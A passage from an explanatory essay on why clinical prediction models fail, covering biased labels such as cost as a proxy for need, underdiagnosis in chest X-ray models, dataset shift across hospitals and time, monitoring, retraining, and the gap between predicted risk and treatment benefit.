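More records and a more flexible model bring the predictions closer to this best prediction, but they don't shrink the last term, which depends on how people produced the labels.

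Suppose 20% of patients in each of two equally large groups have a disease. Doctors diagnose every case in the first group but only 70% of cases in the second, so 14% of the second group have the label "yes". A model trained on 500 patients might predict 10% or 18% for the second group by chance. A model trained on five million will predict almost exactly 14% if its inputs identify each patient's group. If they don't, it will predict 17% for everyone, which is too low for both groups.

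A model that predicts cost as a proxy for need can give the same score to patients with different needs. Suppose each chronic condition costs $2,000 a year in one group and $1,600 in another, where patients find it harder to see a doctor. If the model correctly predicts $8,000 for a patient in each group, the first patient has four conditions and the second has five. The better the model predicts cost, the more consistently it gives these two patients the same score.

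### The score that predicted cost

In *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm*, Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues (2019) studied a commercial tool that scored patients at a large academic hospital. They had unusually good access, obtaining the tool's inputs, its outputs and the label it was trained to predict. The hospital used the scores to select patients for a care management programme, which gives people with complex illnesses dedicated nurses and extra appointments. The tool used a year of insurance claims, including diagnoses, drugs and costs but not race, to predict each patient's total medical costs for the following year. Patients above the 97th percentile automatically qualified for the programme, and the hospital asked primary care doctors to consider enrolling those above the 55th. By industry estimates, health systems and insurers apply tools of this kind to about 200 million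 people in the United States each year.

The researchers compared insured patients, 6,079 Black and 43,539 White, between 2013 and 2015. The score was fair when judged by its own label, cost. At the median score, Black patients later had costs of $5,147 and White patients $4,995. In the top 5% of scores, the costs were $35,541 for Black patients and $34,059 for White patients.

When the researchers compared patients with the same score, they found that Black patients were sicker than White patients. At the 97th percentile, Black patients had 4.8 active chronic conditions and White patients had 3.8, a 26.3% difference. The true gap may be larger, because patients with less access to care tend to have fewer of their illnesses diagnosed. In physical measurements, Black patients also had higher blood pressure, more severe diabetes, worse kidney function and more severe anaemia than White patients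 with the same score. The researchers estimated that the difference in diabetes alone corresponded to a 30% difference in death rates.

The score went wrong because American health care spends less on Black patients than on equally ill white patients. Among patients with the same number of chronic conditions, Black patients cost $1,801 less a year. Among patients with the same specific illnesses, the difference was $1,144. Black patients had lower spending on surgery and specialists, and higher spending on emergency visits and dialysis. The researchers could not separate the causes, but they suggest several, including lack of transport, the demands of work and child care, distrust of doctors, and doctors' own prejudices.

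The researchers simulated replacing healthier White patients above the threshold with sicker Black patients below it, until Black and White patients at the threshold were equally ill. The Black share of those automatically selected rose from 17.7% to 46.5%. This increase is a good measure of the gap, but it is a poor forecast of whom a repaired score would select, because the simulation brought in only sick Black patients from below the threshold and a repaired score would also bring in sick White patients.

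### One dataset, three labels

An experiment by Obermeyer and colleagues gives a better forecast. They trained three new models on the same patients with the same method, without race as an input, and changed only the label. The first model predicted total costs, the second predicted avoidable costs (those from emergency visits and hospital stays), and the third predicted how many chronic conditions would flare up that year. The table describes the 3% of held-back patients whom each model scored highest.

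| Label | Share of all costs | Share of avoidable costs | Share of chronic conditions | Black patients in the group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total costs | 16.5% | 18.7% | 10.5% | 14.1% |
| Avoidable costs | 14.2% | 21.5% | 13.0% | 21.0% |
| Chronic conditions | 12.1% | 18.2% | 14.8% | 26.7% |

Patients in the conditions model's high-risk group accounted for 18.2% of avoidable costs, almost as much as the 18.7% for the total-cost model's group. But the proportion of Black patients was nearly twice as high in the conditions model's group as in the total-cost model's. A developer who compared the models only on how well they predicted avoidable costs would have had little reason to prefer either.

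There were practical reasons to choose cost as the label. The programme existed partly to save money, and the Society of Actuaries had used cost to compare ten of the most widely used algorithms. Obermeyer told Scientific American, in *Racial Bias Found in a Major Health Care Risk Algorithm*, that cost is "a very efficient way to summarize" patients' needs and that the data need no cleaning. *Representational Veracity in Data Science Health Research* argues that cost would have passed the conventional checks of a measure's validity, because it is well recorded and reflects how much care people use. Those checks would not have tested whether equally ill people use equal amounts of care.

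Black patients were sicker than White patients with the same care score, which is stronger evidence that the cost model was unfair than the jump from 14.1% to 26.7%. The jump does not prove unfairness by itself. Coots, Linn and colleagues (2024) accept the stronger evidence and call cost a poor proxy for need, but in *Racial Bias in Clinical and Population Health Algorithms* they warn against judging a tool by how many people it selects from each group. In a lung cancer screening trial, 74% of Black participants, 62% of White participants and 36% of Hispanic participants had a risk above 2%, the recommended threshold for a scan. Screening 62% of every group would deny scans to Black people likely to benefit and give them to Hispanic people for whom the harms probably outweigh the benefits.

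### How little doctors corrected the score

The hospital used both the software's scores and doctors' reviews to decide enrolment. The doctors had information from patients' medical records, which gave them a chance to notice people whose scores were too low. Of the sample, 1.3% enrolled. The table compares these patients with those other methods would have chosen.

| Method of choosing patients | Black patients | Share of all chronic conditions |
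|---|---|---|
| Actual enrolment | 19.2% | 3.3% |
| Lottery among patients with similar scores | 18.3% | 3.4% |
| Most predicted conditions among patients with similar scores | 26.9% | 6.4% |

Doctors' decisions raised the Black share of enrolled patients by 0.9 percentage points compared with a lottery, a difference that could be due to chance. Using predicted conditions to choose among patients with similar scores would have raised it by 8.6 points, so doctors achieved about a tenth of that increase. The patients who enrolled also had no more chronic conditions than patients picked by lottery would have had.

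Doctors may have had good reasons for their choices, such as a patient's willingness to take part, and administrative rules also limited who could enrol. But the result counts against the idea that a clinician will notice a tool's errors. A doctor who reviews one patient at a time can see that the patient is ill, but would have to compare thousands of records to see that Black patients are consistently sicker than White patients with the same score.

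### What the manufacturer did

After finishing their analysis, the researchers contacted the manufacturer, which repeated the work on 3,695,943 commercially insured patients and found the same problem. At the same scores, Black patients in this group had 48,772 more active chronic conditions in total than White patients. The researchers and the manufacturer then tried a label that combined predictions of health and cost, without changing the inputs or the training process. This reduced the excess to 7,758 conditions, a drop of 84%.

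The study did not name the company, but Fierce Healthcare's *New York insurance regulator to probe Optum algorithm for racial bias* identifies it as Optum, part of UnitedHealth Group. New York's financial and health regulators wrote to UnitedHealth's chief executive that the results were "unlawful in New York", whether or not the company had intended them. According to GovTech's *NY Regulators Probe for Racial Bias in Health-Care Algorithm*, they wanted the company to stop using the algorithm unless it could show that the algorithm was not biased.

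The manufacturer's response is encouraging because changing the label removed most of the gap without any new statistical technique. However, the 84% comes from a test on stored records. In 2019 the researchers still hoped to include the change in a future version, so the figure doesn't measure how many more Black patients got a nurse.

### Later audits of the same case

Obermeyer and colleagues could not publish patients' records, so they released synthetic data generated to resemble them. Modenesi, Chen and colleagues (2026) used these data in *Where Is a Prediction Model Miscalibrated, and for Whom?* to examine what an ordinary calibration check would have found. They converted each cost score into a predicted number of chronic conditions. The predictions averaged 1.35 conditions, almost matching the observed average of 1.36.

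When they then sorted patients into groups with similar medical histories, they found that the score underestimated illness by 0.78 conditions in the sickest third of the records and overestimated it in the healthier groups. These errors cancelled out in the average. The errors disadvantaged Black patients in two ways. Black patients were more likely to be in the sickest group (49% of them, against 33% of White patients), and within that group the score underestimated their illness by 0.61 conditions more than it did for White patients.

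Modenesi and colleagues also trained two new models that differed only in their label. The model trained on cost underestimated Black patients' illness, relative to White patients', by 0.47 conditions more than the model trained on health, which still had a small gap of 0.13. The cost model also overestimated women's illness by 0.73 conditions more than men's, which an audit of race alone would have missed. All these results come from synthetic records, so the exact sizes may not hold for real patients, but they agree with the original study on the direction and cause of the racial gap.

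Developers may not need a large audit to spot such a problem. *Detecting, Characterizing, and Mitigating Implicit and Explicit Racial Biases* reports that a method called AEquity could identify the least biased of the same three labels from 1,024 patients, about 3% of the available data. However, AEquity compares existing labels, so it would not help a developer who had only the cost label.

### Under-diagnosis in chest X-rays

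The cost figures were accurate, but the labels used to train models that read chest X-rays may be wrong more often for some patients than for others. Seyyed-Kalantari, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *Underdiagnosis bias of artificial intelligence algorithms applied to chest radiographs*, trained models on three public collections totalling 707,626 images. They measured underdiagnosis, meaning how often a model reported "no finding" for a patient whose label recorded a disease.

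In images from a Boston hospital, the models more often called sick patients healthy if they were women, under 20, Black or Hispanic, or on Medicaid, the public insurance programme for people with low incomes. These groups also had fewer false alarms, so the models were biased towards calling them healthy rather than making more mistakes of every kind. The pattern was different in images from the National Institutes of Health, where men and people over 80 had the highest rates of missed disease, though the result for the over-80s was based on very few images.

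Software extracted the labels from radiologists' reports, so if radiologists miss disease more often in some groups, the labels contain the same misses. Seyyed-Kalantari and colleagues warn that the labels are "not an unbiased ground truth".

Bernhardt, Jones and Glocker (2022) replied in *Potential sources of dataset bias complicate investigation of underdiagnosis* that this warning undermines the study's own test, because the test images came from the same collections as the training images. Suppose 200 of 1,000 women have a disease and radiologists missed 60 of them. If the test uses the radiologists' labels, a model that copies the radiologists exactly will show no errors, while a model that finds all 200 cases will appear to raise 60 false alarms. The test can therefore be wrong in either direction about whether a model is fair.

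They offered another explanation for the gaps. In one of the collections, 7% to 9% of images of women over 40 showed no disease, depending on race, compared with 14% to 21% for women under 40. They argued that a single threshold will produce different error rates in groups whose health differs this much, even if every label is correct. Developers can correct for that by reweighting the data or adjusting thresholds. If the labels are wrong, relabeling the images is the most effective remedy, and perhaps the only one.

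Newer evidence doesn't settle how much of the gap comes from labels. *From Detection to Mitigation* (2025) found that radiologists who read the same images disagreed about equally often for most groups, and concluded that label noise was probably not a major cause. This is evidence against random error, but it can't rule out errors that radiologists share, such as all overlooking the same sign in women, because they would still agree with each other.

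*Demographic bias of expert-level vision-language foundation models in medical imaging* (Yang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) tested a model that had learned from X-rays paired with radiologists' written reports, without any disease labels. On 666 images, the model matched or beat three radiologists at detecting several conditions, but its under-diagnosis rates differed more between demographic groups than theirs did. Dropping the labels therefore didn't solve the problem, and the model was probably doing more than copying radiologists' mistakes. It could also identify Black patients from their X-rays with an AUROC of 0.78, while radiologists did only slightly better than guessing.

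### An experiment with deliberately wrong labels

In *Exploring the interplay of label bias with subgroup size and separability*, Stanley, Mehta and colleagues (2025) deliberately introduced label errors to isolate their effect. They trained models to recognise dense breast tissue in mammograms. In one group at a time, they changed the label to "not dense" for 30% of the patients in the lower of the two dense categories. Most groups were defined by the make of the scanner, which a model could identify perfectly from the image. For comparison, they made the same change within a randomly chosen third of the images, which no model could tell apart from the rest.

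The table shows sensitivity in the affected group, always measured against the original labels. The last two columns differ only in the labels the researchers used to set the threshold.

| Affected group | No wrong labels | Threshold set with correct labels | Threshold set with wrong labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hologic scanners (89% of images) | 91.5% | 89.8% | 51.8% |
| GE scanners (8%) | 91.4% | 78.0% | 72.6% |
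| Fujifilm scanners (3%) | 92.3% | 75.0% | 72.8% |
| Random third | 91.6% | 91.0% | 82.6% |

When the label errors affected the Hologic images, the model still ranked those images well. Most of the lost sensitivity came from the threshold, which the researchers had set to allow a 10% false alarm rate. Dense images with the wrong label counted as false alarms, which pushed the threshold up. A hospital in this position could recover most of the lost sensitivity by correcting the labels in a modest sample and choosing a new threshold.

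That remedy helped the small groups much less. The model had learned a separate, faulty rule for GE or Fujifilm images, while the threshold depended mostly on Hologic images. The same could happen to ethnic minorities if their labels are worse, because they are often a small share of the training data and models can partly recognise race from an X-ray. The experiment grouped images by scanner rather than race and assumed that the original labels were correct, so it shows how the damage can happen but not how often.

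### Asking patients about their knees

An expert's label can also miss something that patients can report themselves. Doctors grade knee arthritis from X-rays on a scale developed decades ago in white British populations. Black patients report much more knee pain than others with the same grade. One explanation is that the extra pain comes from outside the knee, for instance from stress. In 2021 a team that included two of the researchers behind the care score audit tested whether the grades instead overlook physical damage.

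The team trained a neural network on 25,049 knee X-rays, using the patient's own pain score as the label instead of the radiologist's grade. They tested it on 1,295 other patients. Black patients' pain scores were 10.6 points worse than those of other patients. Adjusting for the radiologists' grades reduced the gap to 9.7 points, so the grades explained 9% of it. Adjusting for the network's predictions reduced it to 6.1 points, so the predictions explained 43%. A network trained to reproduce the grades could have matched the radiologists perfectly without finding the signs of pain in the X-rays that the grades miss.

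The network predicted pain better than the grades did within each racial group, which it could not have done just by recognising Black patients and predicting more pain for all of them. When the team removed all Black patients from the training data, the network explained about 2.3 times as much of the racial gap as the grades did, compared with 4.9 times for equally large training sets that included them. More varied data can therefore help a great deal when the label is good.

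Pain is still a noisy label. The network explained only 16% of the variation in patients' pain, compared with 10% for the grades, and the team could not say which features of the knee the network was using. They estimated that replacing the grades with the network's predictions would double the share of Black patients' knees that might qualify for replacement surgery, from 11% to 22%. Nobody has shown from these data that the additional patients would benefit from an operation.

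### When a better label exists

A better label is sometimes easy to get. The care score's developers could count diagnoses already in the records, and the knee researchers could use patients' answers to a questionnaire. Coots and colleagues give the example of a model trained only on whether a doctor has ever diagnosed diabetes, which will underestimate risk in groups that seldom see a doctor. They instead used a national survey that gave participants a blood test, which can reveal undiagnosed cases.

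In other cases, developers have to broaden the label to include more conditions. The Framingham score, an early heart-risk calculator, predicted coronary heart disease but not heart failure, which is more common among Black people. Later calculators added other conditions, but a widely used one still left out heart failure. The American Heart Association's newer PREVENT equations include it.

*RISED* (2026), a framework for testing medical AI before use, sets three requirements for a measure of need used to check a model. The measure must not derive from the training label or the data behind it, a clinician must be able to defend it as a measure of need, and it must come from outside the model's data pipeline. Cost fails the first two requirements as a check on the care score. A count of chronic conditions is much easier to defend, but it partly depends on the same diagnoses that appear in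 insurance claims. Blood pressure readings and blood test results are more independent, but they are available only for patients who attend appointments.

If no measure meets all three conditions, the audit is inconclusive under the framework. Sepsis comes close to this, because the usual labels, like the billing codes used for Epic's first model, depend on what staff noticed. Old X-rays are also difficult. Radiologists can reread them, but they may miss the same thing again unless they have a later scan or diagnosis for comparison.

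Even the repaired care score has no ideal label. The programme's managers want to know which patients would benefit most from a nurse, and they assume these are the sickest. But some very sick patients may be beyond a nurse's help, while patients with a single badly controlled condition might avoid a hospital stay with that help. A patient's record shows what happened with a nurse or without one, never both, so developers can't look up the benefit and use it as a label.

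## What happens when the hospital, the patients or medical practice differ from the training data?

A model can fail at another hospital, or at the same one a few years later, even if every training label was correct and recorded exactly what the hospital wanted to know. This is because the model learns from a particular group of patients, treated at certain hospitals in certain years.

### Three kinds of deployment shift

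*Unsupervised Characterization of Temporal Dataset Shifts as an Early Indicator* (Fernández-Narro, Ferri et al., 2025) distinguishes three kinds of shift according to which part of the data has changed.

In covariate shift, the mix of patients changes. For example, a city hospital that takes over rural clinics may start to see older people with different illnesses. A model that gave the correct risk for every combination of inputs would still be accurate, but a real model was trained on few patients like these and has to extrapolate.

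In prior probability shift, the disease is more or less common than in the training data, as happened when the hospital in the first example lent its kidney tool to a surgical clinic.

Concept shift happens when the same signs come to mean something else. *The Clinician and Dataset Shift in Artificial Intelligence* (Finlayson, Subbaswamy and colleagues, 2021) mentions troponin, a protein that damaged heart muscle releases into the blood. Newer tests pick up much smaller amounts, so a detectable level is weaker evidence of a heart attack than it used to be. Watson for Oncology had a similar problem abroad, where doctors treated the same cancers differently from doctors in New York.

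### The same test where disease is rarer

Prior probability shift is the easiest kind to calculate. Take an invented test with a sensitivity of 90% that wrongly flags 10% of patients without the disease. If the rate is the share of patients who have the disease, then

PPV = (sensitivity × rate) / (sensitivity × rate + false alarm rate × (1 − rate))

The table applies this to 1,000 patients at each of three hospitals.

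| Patients with the disease | Correct alerts | False alerts | PPV | Missed cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 180 | 80 | 69% | 20 |
| 50 | 45 | 95 | 32% | 5 |
| 10 | 9 | 99 | 8% | 1 |

Nurses at the first hospital would learn to trust most alerts, while those at the third would find that 11 out of 12 are false.

In *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018) trained a model on chest X-rays from the National Institutes of Health (NIH) and set its threshold at each hospital to catch 95% of pneumonia cases. Its positive predictive value (PPV), the share of flagged X-rays that had a pneumonia label, was 1.5% at the NIH and 40.1% at Mount Sinai Hospital in New York. The model was slightly worse at ranking patients at Mount Sinai, with an AUROC of 0.70 against 0.75 at the NIH, but its PPV was higher because about a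 third of Mount Sinai's X-rays had a pneumonia label, compared with 1.2% of the NIH's.

Predicted risks also become inaccurate, but a hospital that knows how common the condition is among its own patients can correct them with arithmetic. In the kidney example, a predicted risk of 20% means odds of 1 to 4. The overall odds of injury are 1 to 19 at the hospital and 1 to 99 at the surgical clinic, so the clinic's odds are about 0.19 times the hospital's. Multiplying the patient's odds by 0.19 gives a risk of just under 5%. The correction works only if injured patients look the same in both places, and so do uninjured patients.

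### A model that recognised the hospital

Zech and colleagues also trained a model on X-rays from both the NIH and Mount Sinai. Its AUROC was 0.93 on held-back images from those two sources, but 0.82 on images from a network of hospitals in Indiana.

The model scored only 0.73 on the NIH images alone and 0.81 on the Mount Sinai images alone, which suggests that its combined score depended partly on telling the hospitals apart. In the combined test, nearly three-quarters of the pairs consisted of a Mount Sinai patient with pneumonia and an NIH patient without it. A model can put such a pair in the right order by recognizing which hospital each image came from. A program that gave every patient their hospital's average rate of pneumonia, without using the images, scored 0.86 on the combined test.

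The researchers trained a network to identify the source of an X-ray, and it was right for 99.95% of the NIH images. One clue was a metal token that technicians place in the corner of the picture, but most other parts of the image were enough on their own to identify the source.

To test whether the difference in disease rates explained the result, the researchers built training sets of 20,000 patients, half from each hospital, with pneumonia in 5% of the total. When both hospitals had the same rate, the AUROC was 0.74 on images from those hospitals and 0.73 in Indiana. When 9.9% of the Mount Sinai patients and 0.1% of the NIH patients had pneumonia, the AUROC was 0.90 on images from those hospitals and 0.64 in Indiana. The model did better on images from the two hospitals because it could use the hospital an image came from as a clue to whether the patient had pneumonia. The Indiana figures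 are imprecise because they rest on 39 cases of pneumonia, but the rise from 0.74 to 0.90 is clear.

Training on more hospitals may have helped. The combined model did better in Indiana than the models trained on a single hospital, which scored 0.73 and 0.76, though chance could explain the difference. It would still have been wrong to expect the combined model to score 0.93 there.

Training a model at a single hospital doesn't remove the problem either. At Mount Sinai, the emergency department and the wards used scanners from different manufacturers, and a neural network could tell their portable X-rays apart every time. Pneumonia was more common on the wards, so a model could use the scanner as a clue even if it was trained and used only at Mount Sinai.

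External validation can miss a shortcut that works at every hospital. Doctors treat a collapsed lung by inserting a chest tube, and a model may learn to detect the tube instead of the collapsed lung. It would then do well at any hospital whose test images include treated patients, but fail in the emergency department, where patients don't yet have the tube.

*Explainability and Trust in Deep Learning for Cancer Imaging* cites a review of 86 radiology algorithms, of which 81% were less accurate on outside data. Nearly a quarter lost at least 0.1 in AUROC. A hospital should therefore expect some drop in accuracy, although it is not inevitable.

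### Why Epic's first alert did worse at some hospitals

Version 1 of Epic's sepsis model used the same weights everywhere, so differences in its performance between hospitals must come from the patients, the records or the care. According to Michigan Medicine, Lyons and colleagues (2023) compared the model's performance at nine hospitals, using more than 800,000 patient encounters from January 2020 to June 2022. It did worse at hospitals where sepsis, cancer and having several illnesses were more common.

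The researchers suggest that sepsis is harder to distinguish from a very sick patient's other problems. A fast pulse stands out in someone recovering from a knee operation, but not on a cancer ward. They conclude that such models may be most useful at hospitals whose patients are less severely ill. The study covered only nine hospitals, and a hospital with many cancer patients will probably also have more sepsis, so it is hard to say which of the three factors matters most. The data also come entirely from the pandemic.

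Measurements within one hospital support their explanation. *Service-Specific Heterogeneity in Sepsis Variable Significance and Machine Learning Model Performance* reports that 95.1% of the clinical variables had a statistically significant link with sepsis in the emergency department, compared with 37.7% in intensive care. Some of this gap could arise because a department with fewer patients produces fewer significant results. But familiar signs such as the white blood cell count did not distinguish septic patients from others in some departments, and only lactate did so in all nine. Machine learning models maintained their performance across departments better than scores based on fixed rules, presumably because the models could combine many weak signs.

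Version 2 also varied widely between health systems, as Wong and colleagues found, even though each had trained its own copy.

### Sepsis alerts in the first weeks of COVID-19

Michigan's hospital paused its Epic sepsis alerts in April 2020, three to four weeks after it admitted its first COVID-19 patient, because nurses said there were too many alerts. Wong, Cao and colleagues (2021) later checked this in *Quantification of Sepsis Model Alerts in 24 US Hospitals* by counting alerts in four health systems, including Michigan's, using the same threshold of 6 and at most one alert per patient per day.

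From three weeks before the first COVID-19 cases to three weeks after, the number of patients in the hospitals fell from 10,159 to 6,634, while daily alerts rose from 953 to 1,363. The share of patients with an alert rose from 9% to 21%, and two weeks later it was 23%.

Part of this rise occurred because hospitals had cancelled planned operations, so many of their healthier patients were gone. But even if none of the missing patients had ever set off an alert, the earlier 953 alerts a day would have equalled only 14% of the remaining patients. The other 410 alerts a day came from a change in which patients were in the hospitals or in what was wrong with them.

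Finlayson and colleagues, one of whom chaired the committee that switched the alert off, call the alerts spurious. They say the pandemic had changed the relation between fever and bacterial sepsis, which would make this a concept shift. That is plausible because COVID-19 causes fever without bacteria, but the number of alerts can't confirm it because nobody measured how many were correct. More than a quarter of patients admitted in the first wave needed intensive care or died, so many of the alerts may have been for patients in real danger.

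Pausing the alerts was reasonable either way. Hospitals had planned their response to alerts around bacterial sepsis, and antibiotics don't treat viruses. Nurses on an understaffed ward also lose time to alerts that a patient with COVID-19 is very ill.

### Google's eye screening in Thai clinics

The conditions in which staff collect the data can also differ from those in training. Diabetic retinopathy is damage to the retina that can blind people with diabetes unless doctors treat it early. Google trained a model to detect it in photographs of the eye. Thailand was a promising place to use the model because it had about 4.5 million diabetic patients and only 200 retina specialists. Nurses there took the photographs and sent them away for assessment, which could take ten weeks. The model could in principle produce a result in ten minutes.

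*Deep learning versus human graders for classifying diabetic retinopathy severity* reports that a deep learning model had a sensitivity of 97% and a specificity of 96% on 25,326 stored photographs from Thailand's screening programme. Human graders had a sensitivity of 74%. But the test used only photographs clear enough to grade.

Beede, Baylor and colleagues observed and interviewed nurses using the tool at 11 Thai clinics for *A Human-Centered Evaluation of a Deep Learning System Deployed in Clinics* (2020). The tool was designed to reject poor photographs. MIT Technology Review's *Google’s medical AI was super accurate in a lab* reports that it rejected more than a fifth of images, while Retinal Physician's *AI Screening for Diabetic Retinopathy* gives a range of 8% to 39%. Nurses were photographing dozens of patients an hour, often in poor light. Andrew Ng's *From Proof of Concept to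 Production* adds that some clinics left the ceiling lights on, and that one nurse who couldn't get a clear picture took two partial ones and wanted a diagnosis based on both.

Refusing to judge a blurred photograph is safer than guessing, but it leaves the patient without a result. Suppose the tool rejects one patient in five, sick and healthy alike, and judges the rest as accurately as in the earlier test. If all the rejected patients go to a specialist, 23% of healthy people get a referral instead of 4%. If none of them go, the programme detects only 78% of cases instead of 97%.

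Clinics in Thailand at first told patients whose images the tool rejected to see a specialist on another day. This could mean a long journey and lost wages, and some nurses thought the trips were unnecessary. Some patients avoided the tool because they feared being sent to hospital. The tool also had to upload each image, so slow internet connections caused more delays. One nurse said that her clinic had screened only ten patients in two hours.

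The researchers changed the procedure during the study, but not the model. Emma Beede, who led the fieldwork at Google, explains in *Healthcare AI systems that put people at the center* (2020) that eye specialists began to review rejected photographs alongside the patients' records, so that only patients who needed a referral got one.

*Real-time diabetic retinopathy screening by deep learning* (Raumviboonsuk, Nganthavee and colleagues, 2022) reported results for 7,651 patients at nine Thai clinics, where a specialist checked every image as a precaution. The tool's sensitivity for sight-threatening disease was 91.4%, compared with 84.8% for the specialists, and their specificity was almost identical. So the tool read usable photographs at least as well as the specialists did. The study excluded people whose eyes staff could not photograph, and 31.5% of the patients were referred, for reasons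 that included disease, ungradable images and poor eyesight.

The tool has screened more than 600,000 people in India. Brant, Singh and colleagues (2025), a team that included Google staff, checked a random sample of 4,537. *Performance of a Deep Learning Diabetic Retinopathy Algorithm in India* reports a sensitivity of 97.0% and a specificity of 96.4% for severe disease. The tool had graded all the severe cases it missed as moderate. The team recommends such checks for all automated tools after deployment. Google and its partner Perceptra plan about a million screenings in Thailand over ten years, according to The Nation's *Google, Perceptra offer AI-powered diabetic retinopathy screening* (2025).

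### What monitoring can detect

The most direct way to detect a shift is to keep comparing predictions with labels, but this is slow. Suppose the kidney tool covers 1,000 patients a month, 50 of whom have an injury, and its sensitivity falls from 66% to 56%. In the first month it catches 28 injuries instead of 33, a difference that chance often produces. After four months it has caught 112 instead of 132, which is unlikely to be due to chance, but by then it has missed 20 more patients than it would have before the shift.

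Labels can also be late. If a model predicts death within two weeks, the labels for today's patients won't be complete for two weeks, and hospitals then need more time to process their records. Some labels are never recorded, such as those for kidney injuries that nobody measured.

Subasri, Krishnan and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting and Remediating Harmful Data Shifts for the Responsible Deployment*, tested a monitor that needs no labels. They trained a model to predict death within two weeks, using records of 143,049 patients at seven Toronto hospitals. The monitor compares the model's outputs for past and recent patients, using a statistical test of whether both sets could come from the same distribution. Repeating the test every day on the latest 14 days of data shows roughly when a change began.

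The monitor detected differences between teaching and community hospitals, and between patients who came from nursing homes and those who did not. At one hospital, it also detected changes in how often doctors ordered two blood tests, BNP (used to detect heart failure) and D-dimer (used to detect clots). These changes mattered because the model's AUROC fell by 0.12 for patients with respiratory disease. But the monitor detected no shift when two hospitals upgraded their troponin test. It detected a shift from the pandemic only when the researchers analyzed April 2020 separately, not when they pooled the whole period.

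A monitor that doesn't use labels can miss errors in a model's predictions. Suppose a hospital adopts a new drug that halves the rate of kidney injury, and the drug is not among the model's inputs. The inputs and scores look the same as before, but the predicted risks are now twice as high as they should be, and the hospital can detect this only with labels. Such a monitor can also raise a false alarm, because patients can change in ways that don't make the predictions any worse.

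Fernández-Narro and colleagues looked for shifts in the records of more than 40,000 patients at a Boston hospital between 2008 and 2019. They trained a new model on each year's data and tested it on every other year's. The records fell into two periods, before and after American hospitals switched from ICD-9 diagnosis codes (about 13,000 codes) to ICD-10 (about 68,000). Models trained on data from one period did worse on data from the other, even though the researchers had grouped the codes into broad categories to make the two sets comparable.

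They describe their method as an early warning that needs no model, which is accurate for changes in the inputs. Finding concept shifts did require labels, though, because they had to separate patients who died from those who survived. A hospital would already know that it had changed its coding system, so the method would be more valuable for changes that nobody announces, such as a software update that alters how a record stores a blood test.

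At Michigan, nurses noticed the problem. Finlayson and colleagues recommend making it easy for staff to report a tool that has started to behave oddly, and telling them what came of the report. A nurse can notice a flood of alerts within days, but is unlikely to notice when alerts stop coming for patients who need them.

### What retraining repairs

Once a hospital knows that something has changed, the fix depends on what changed. If the disease has become more or less common, correcting the predicted risks and setting a new threshold may be enough. If there are new kinds of patients or photographs, the model needs training on examples of them. If the relation between signs and disease has changed, which is called concept shift, the model needs new labels that reflect the new relation.

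In a simulation on the Toronto records, Subasri and colleagues compared a locked model with versions they retrained over time. During the pandemic, retraining when the monitor detected a shift worked better than leaving the model locked or retraining on a fixed schedule. The best version used the most recent 60 days of data, partly to allow for late labels. Michigan decided to pause its alerts just three to four weeks after its first COVID-19 patient, so this kind of retraining would have come too late there.

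Retraining can also make a model worse. When the researchers trained for too long on recent patients, the model overfitted to them and lost what it had learned from earlier ones, a problem known as catastrophic forgetting. Improving the model for one group of hospitals could also make it worse for another. The more data they added from community hospitals, the worse it performed at teaching hospitals.

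Retraining also cannot fix a label that records the wrong thing, such as medical costs in the care score. The tool may itself have changed the records used to retrain it. I.M. Matters' *AI predictive models shown to be potentially unreliable over time* (2023) describes a simulation of intensive care in which models worsened their own later performance.

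## Does an accurate prediction lead to better care?

Staff can know a patient's risk without knowing which action will help. Even if a hospital's labels are right, its patients resemble those in the training data, and its predictions arrive in time, staff still have to decide what to do about each prediction.

### Pneumonia patients with asthma

In the mid-1990s, an American research project trained several models to predict which patients with pneumonia would die. The plan was to admit high-risk patients to hospital and treat the others at home. Neural networks were the most accurate, with an AUROC of 0.86 on one dataset, against 0.77 for logistic regression, the kind of model in the kidney example. Caruana, Lou and colleagues explain in *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (2015) why the project rejected the networks anyway.

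Another of the project's models consisted of readable rules, one of which was that pneumonia patients with asthma had a lower risk of dying. This was true of the patients in the records because doctors usually sent those with asthma straight to intensive care, where the treatment worked well enough to bring their risk below that of other patients. A hospital that used the rule to decide whom to admit would have sent patients with asthma home, where they would have been in much more danger.

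The labels correctly recorded who died, so they did not cause the problem. Testing the model on held-back patients would not have revealed it, because the patients with asthma in that group had also received intensive care, so a model that learned the rule would have scored better than one that didn't.

The researchers assumed that the neural networks had learned the same pattern. They could have fixed that pattern, for instance by removing asthma from the inputs, but they could not inspect the networks to find out what else needed fixing. They chose logistic regression because they could change its weight for asthma.

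Caruana and colleagues later used data from 14,199 pneumonia patients, 1,542 of whom had died, to train a model whose parts people can inspect one at a time. The model learned the asthma pattern again. It also predicted lower risk for patients with chronic lung disease or a history of chest pain, perhaps because they too get help sooner. AAAS's *Intelligible Machine Learning for Critical Applications Such As Health Care* adds heart disease, and says the researchers believe the old neural network had learned this too without anyone noticing.

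An expert can delete such a pattern or reverse it, but estimating how large the reversed effect should be is harder, because doctors treated few of the patients with asthma at home. Whether the pattern is a mistake depends on how the model is used. Caruana (2022), in *Friends Don't Let Friends Deploy Black Box Models*, says the unrepaired model is a good one for health insurers but needs repair before anyone uses it to choose treatments. Insurers want to predict what will happen to patients under their usual care, while a doctor choosing a treatment needs to know how changing that care would affect them.

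### Risk and benefit

The benefit of a treatment is the difference it makes to a patient's risk:

benefit = risk without treatment − risk with treatment

Here are two invented patients who both need the last bed in intensive care.

| | Risk of death without the bed | Risk of death with the bed | Benefit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patient A | 60% | 58% | 2 points |
| Patient B | 15% | 5% | 10 points |

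Patient A has the higher risk in both columns, so A would get the bed if it were assigned by a perfectly accurate risk score, even though Patient B would gain five times as much from the bed.

Risk is a better guide when a treatment cuts everyone's risk by the same proportion. If a cholesterol drug prevents a quarter of heart attacks, it lowers a 20% risk by five percentage points and a 4% risk by one. Doctors can then reasonably treat the patients with the highest scores. But they know the drug works this way from trials, and could not have learned it from the training of the risk score.

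### A harmful model that looks accurate

*When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* (van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues, 2023) proves that a hospital can check a tool's accuracy after introducing it and still fail to notice that it harms patients. In the paper's example, a hospital wants to give radiotherapy to fewer patients with end-stage cancer because of the side effects. It trains a model to predict who will survive for six months and reserves the treatment for those with the best prospects. Patients with fast-growing tumours have worse prospects, so they no longer get radiotherapy. But they were the patients it helped, because fast-growing tumours respond better to radiation.

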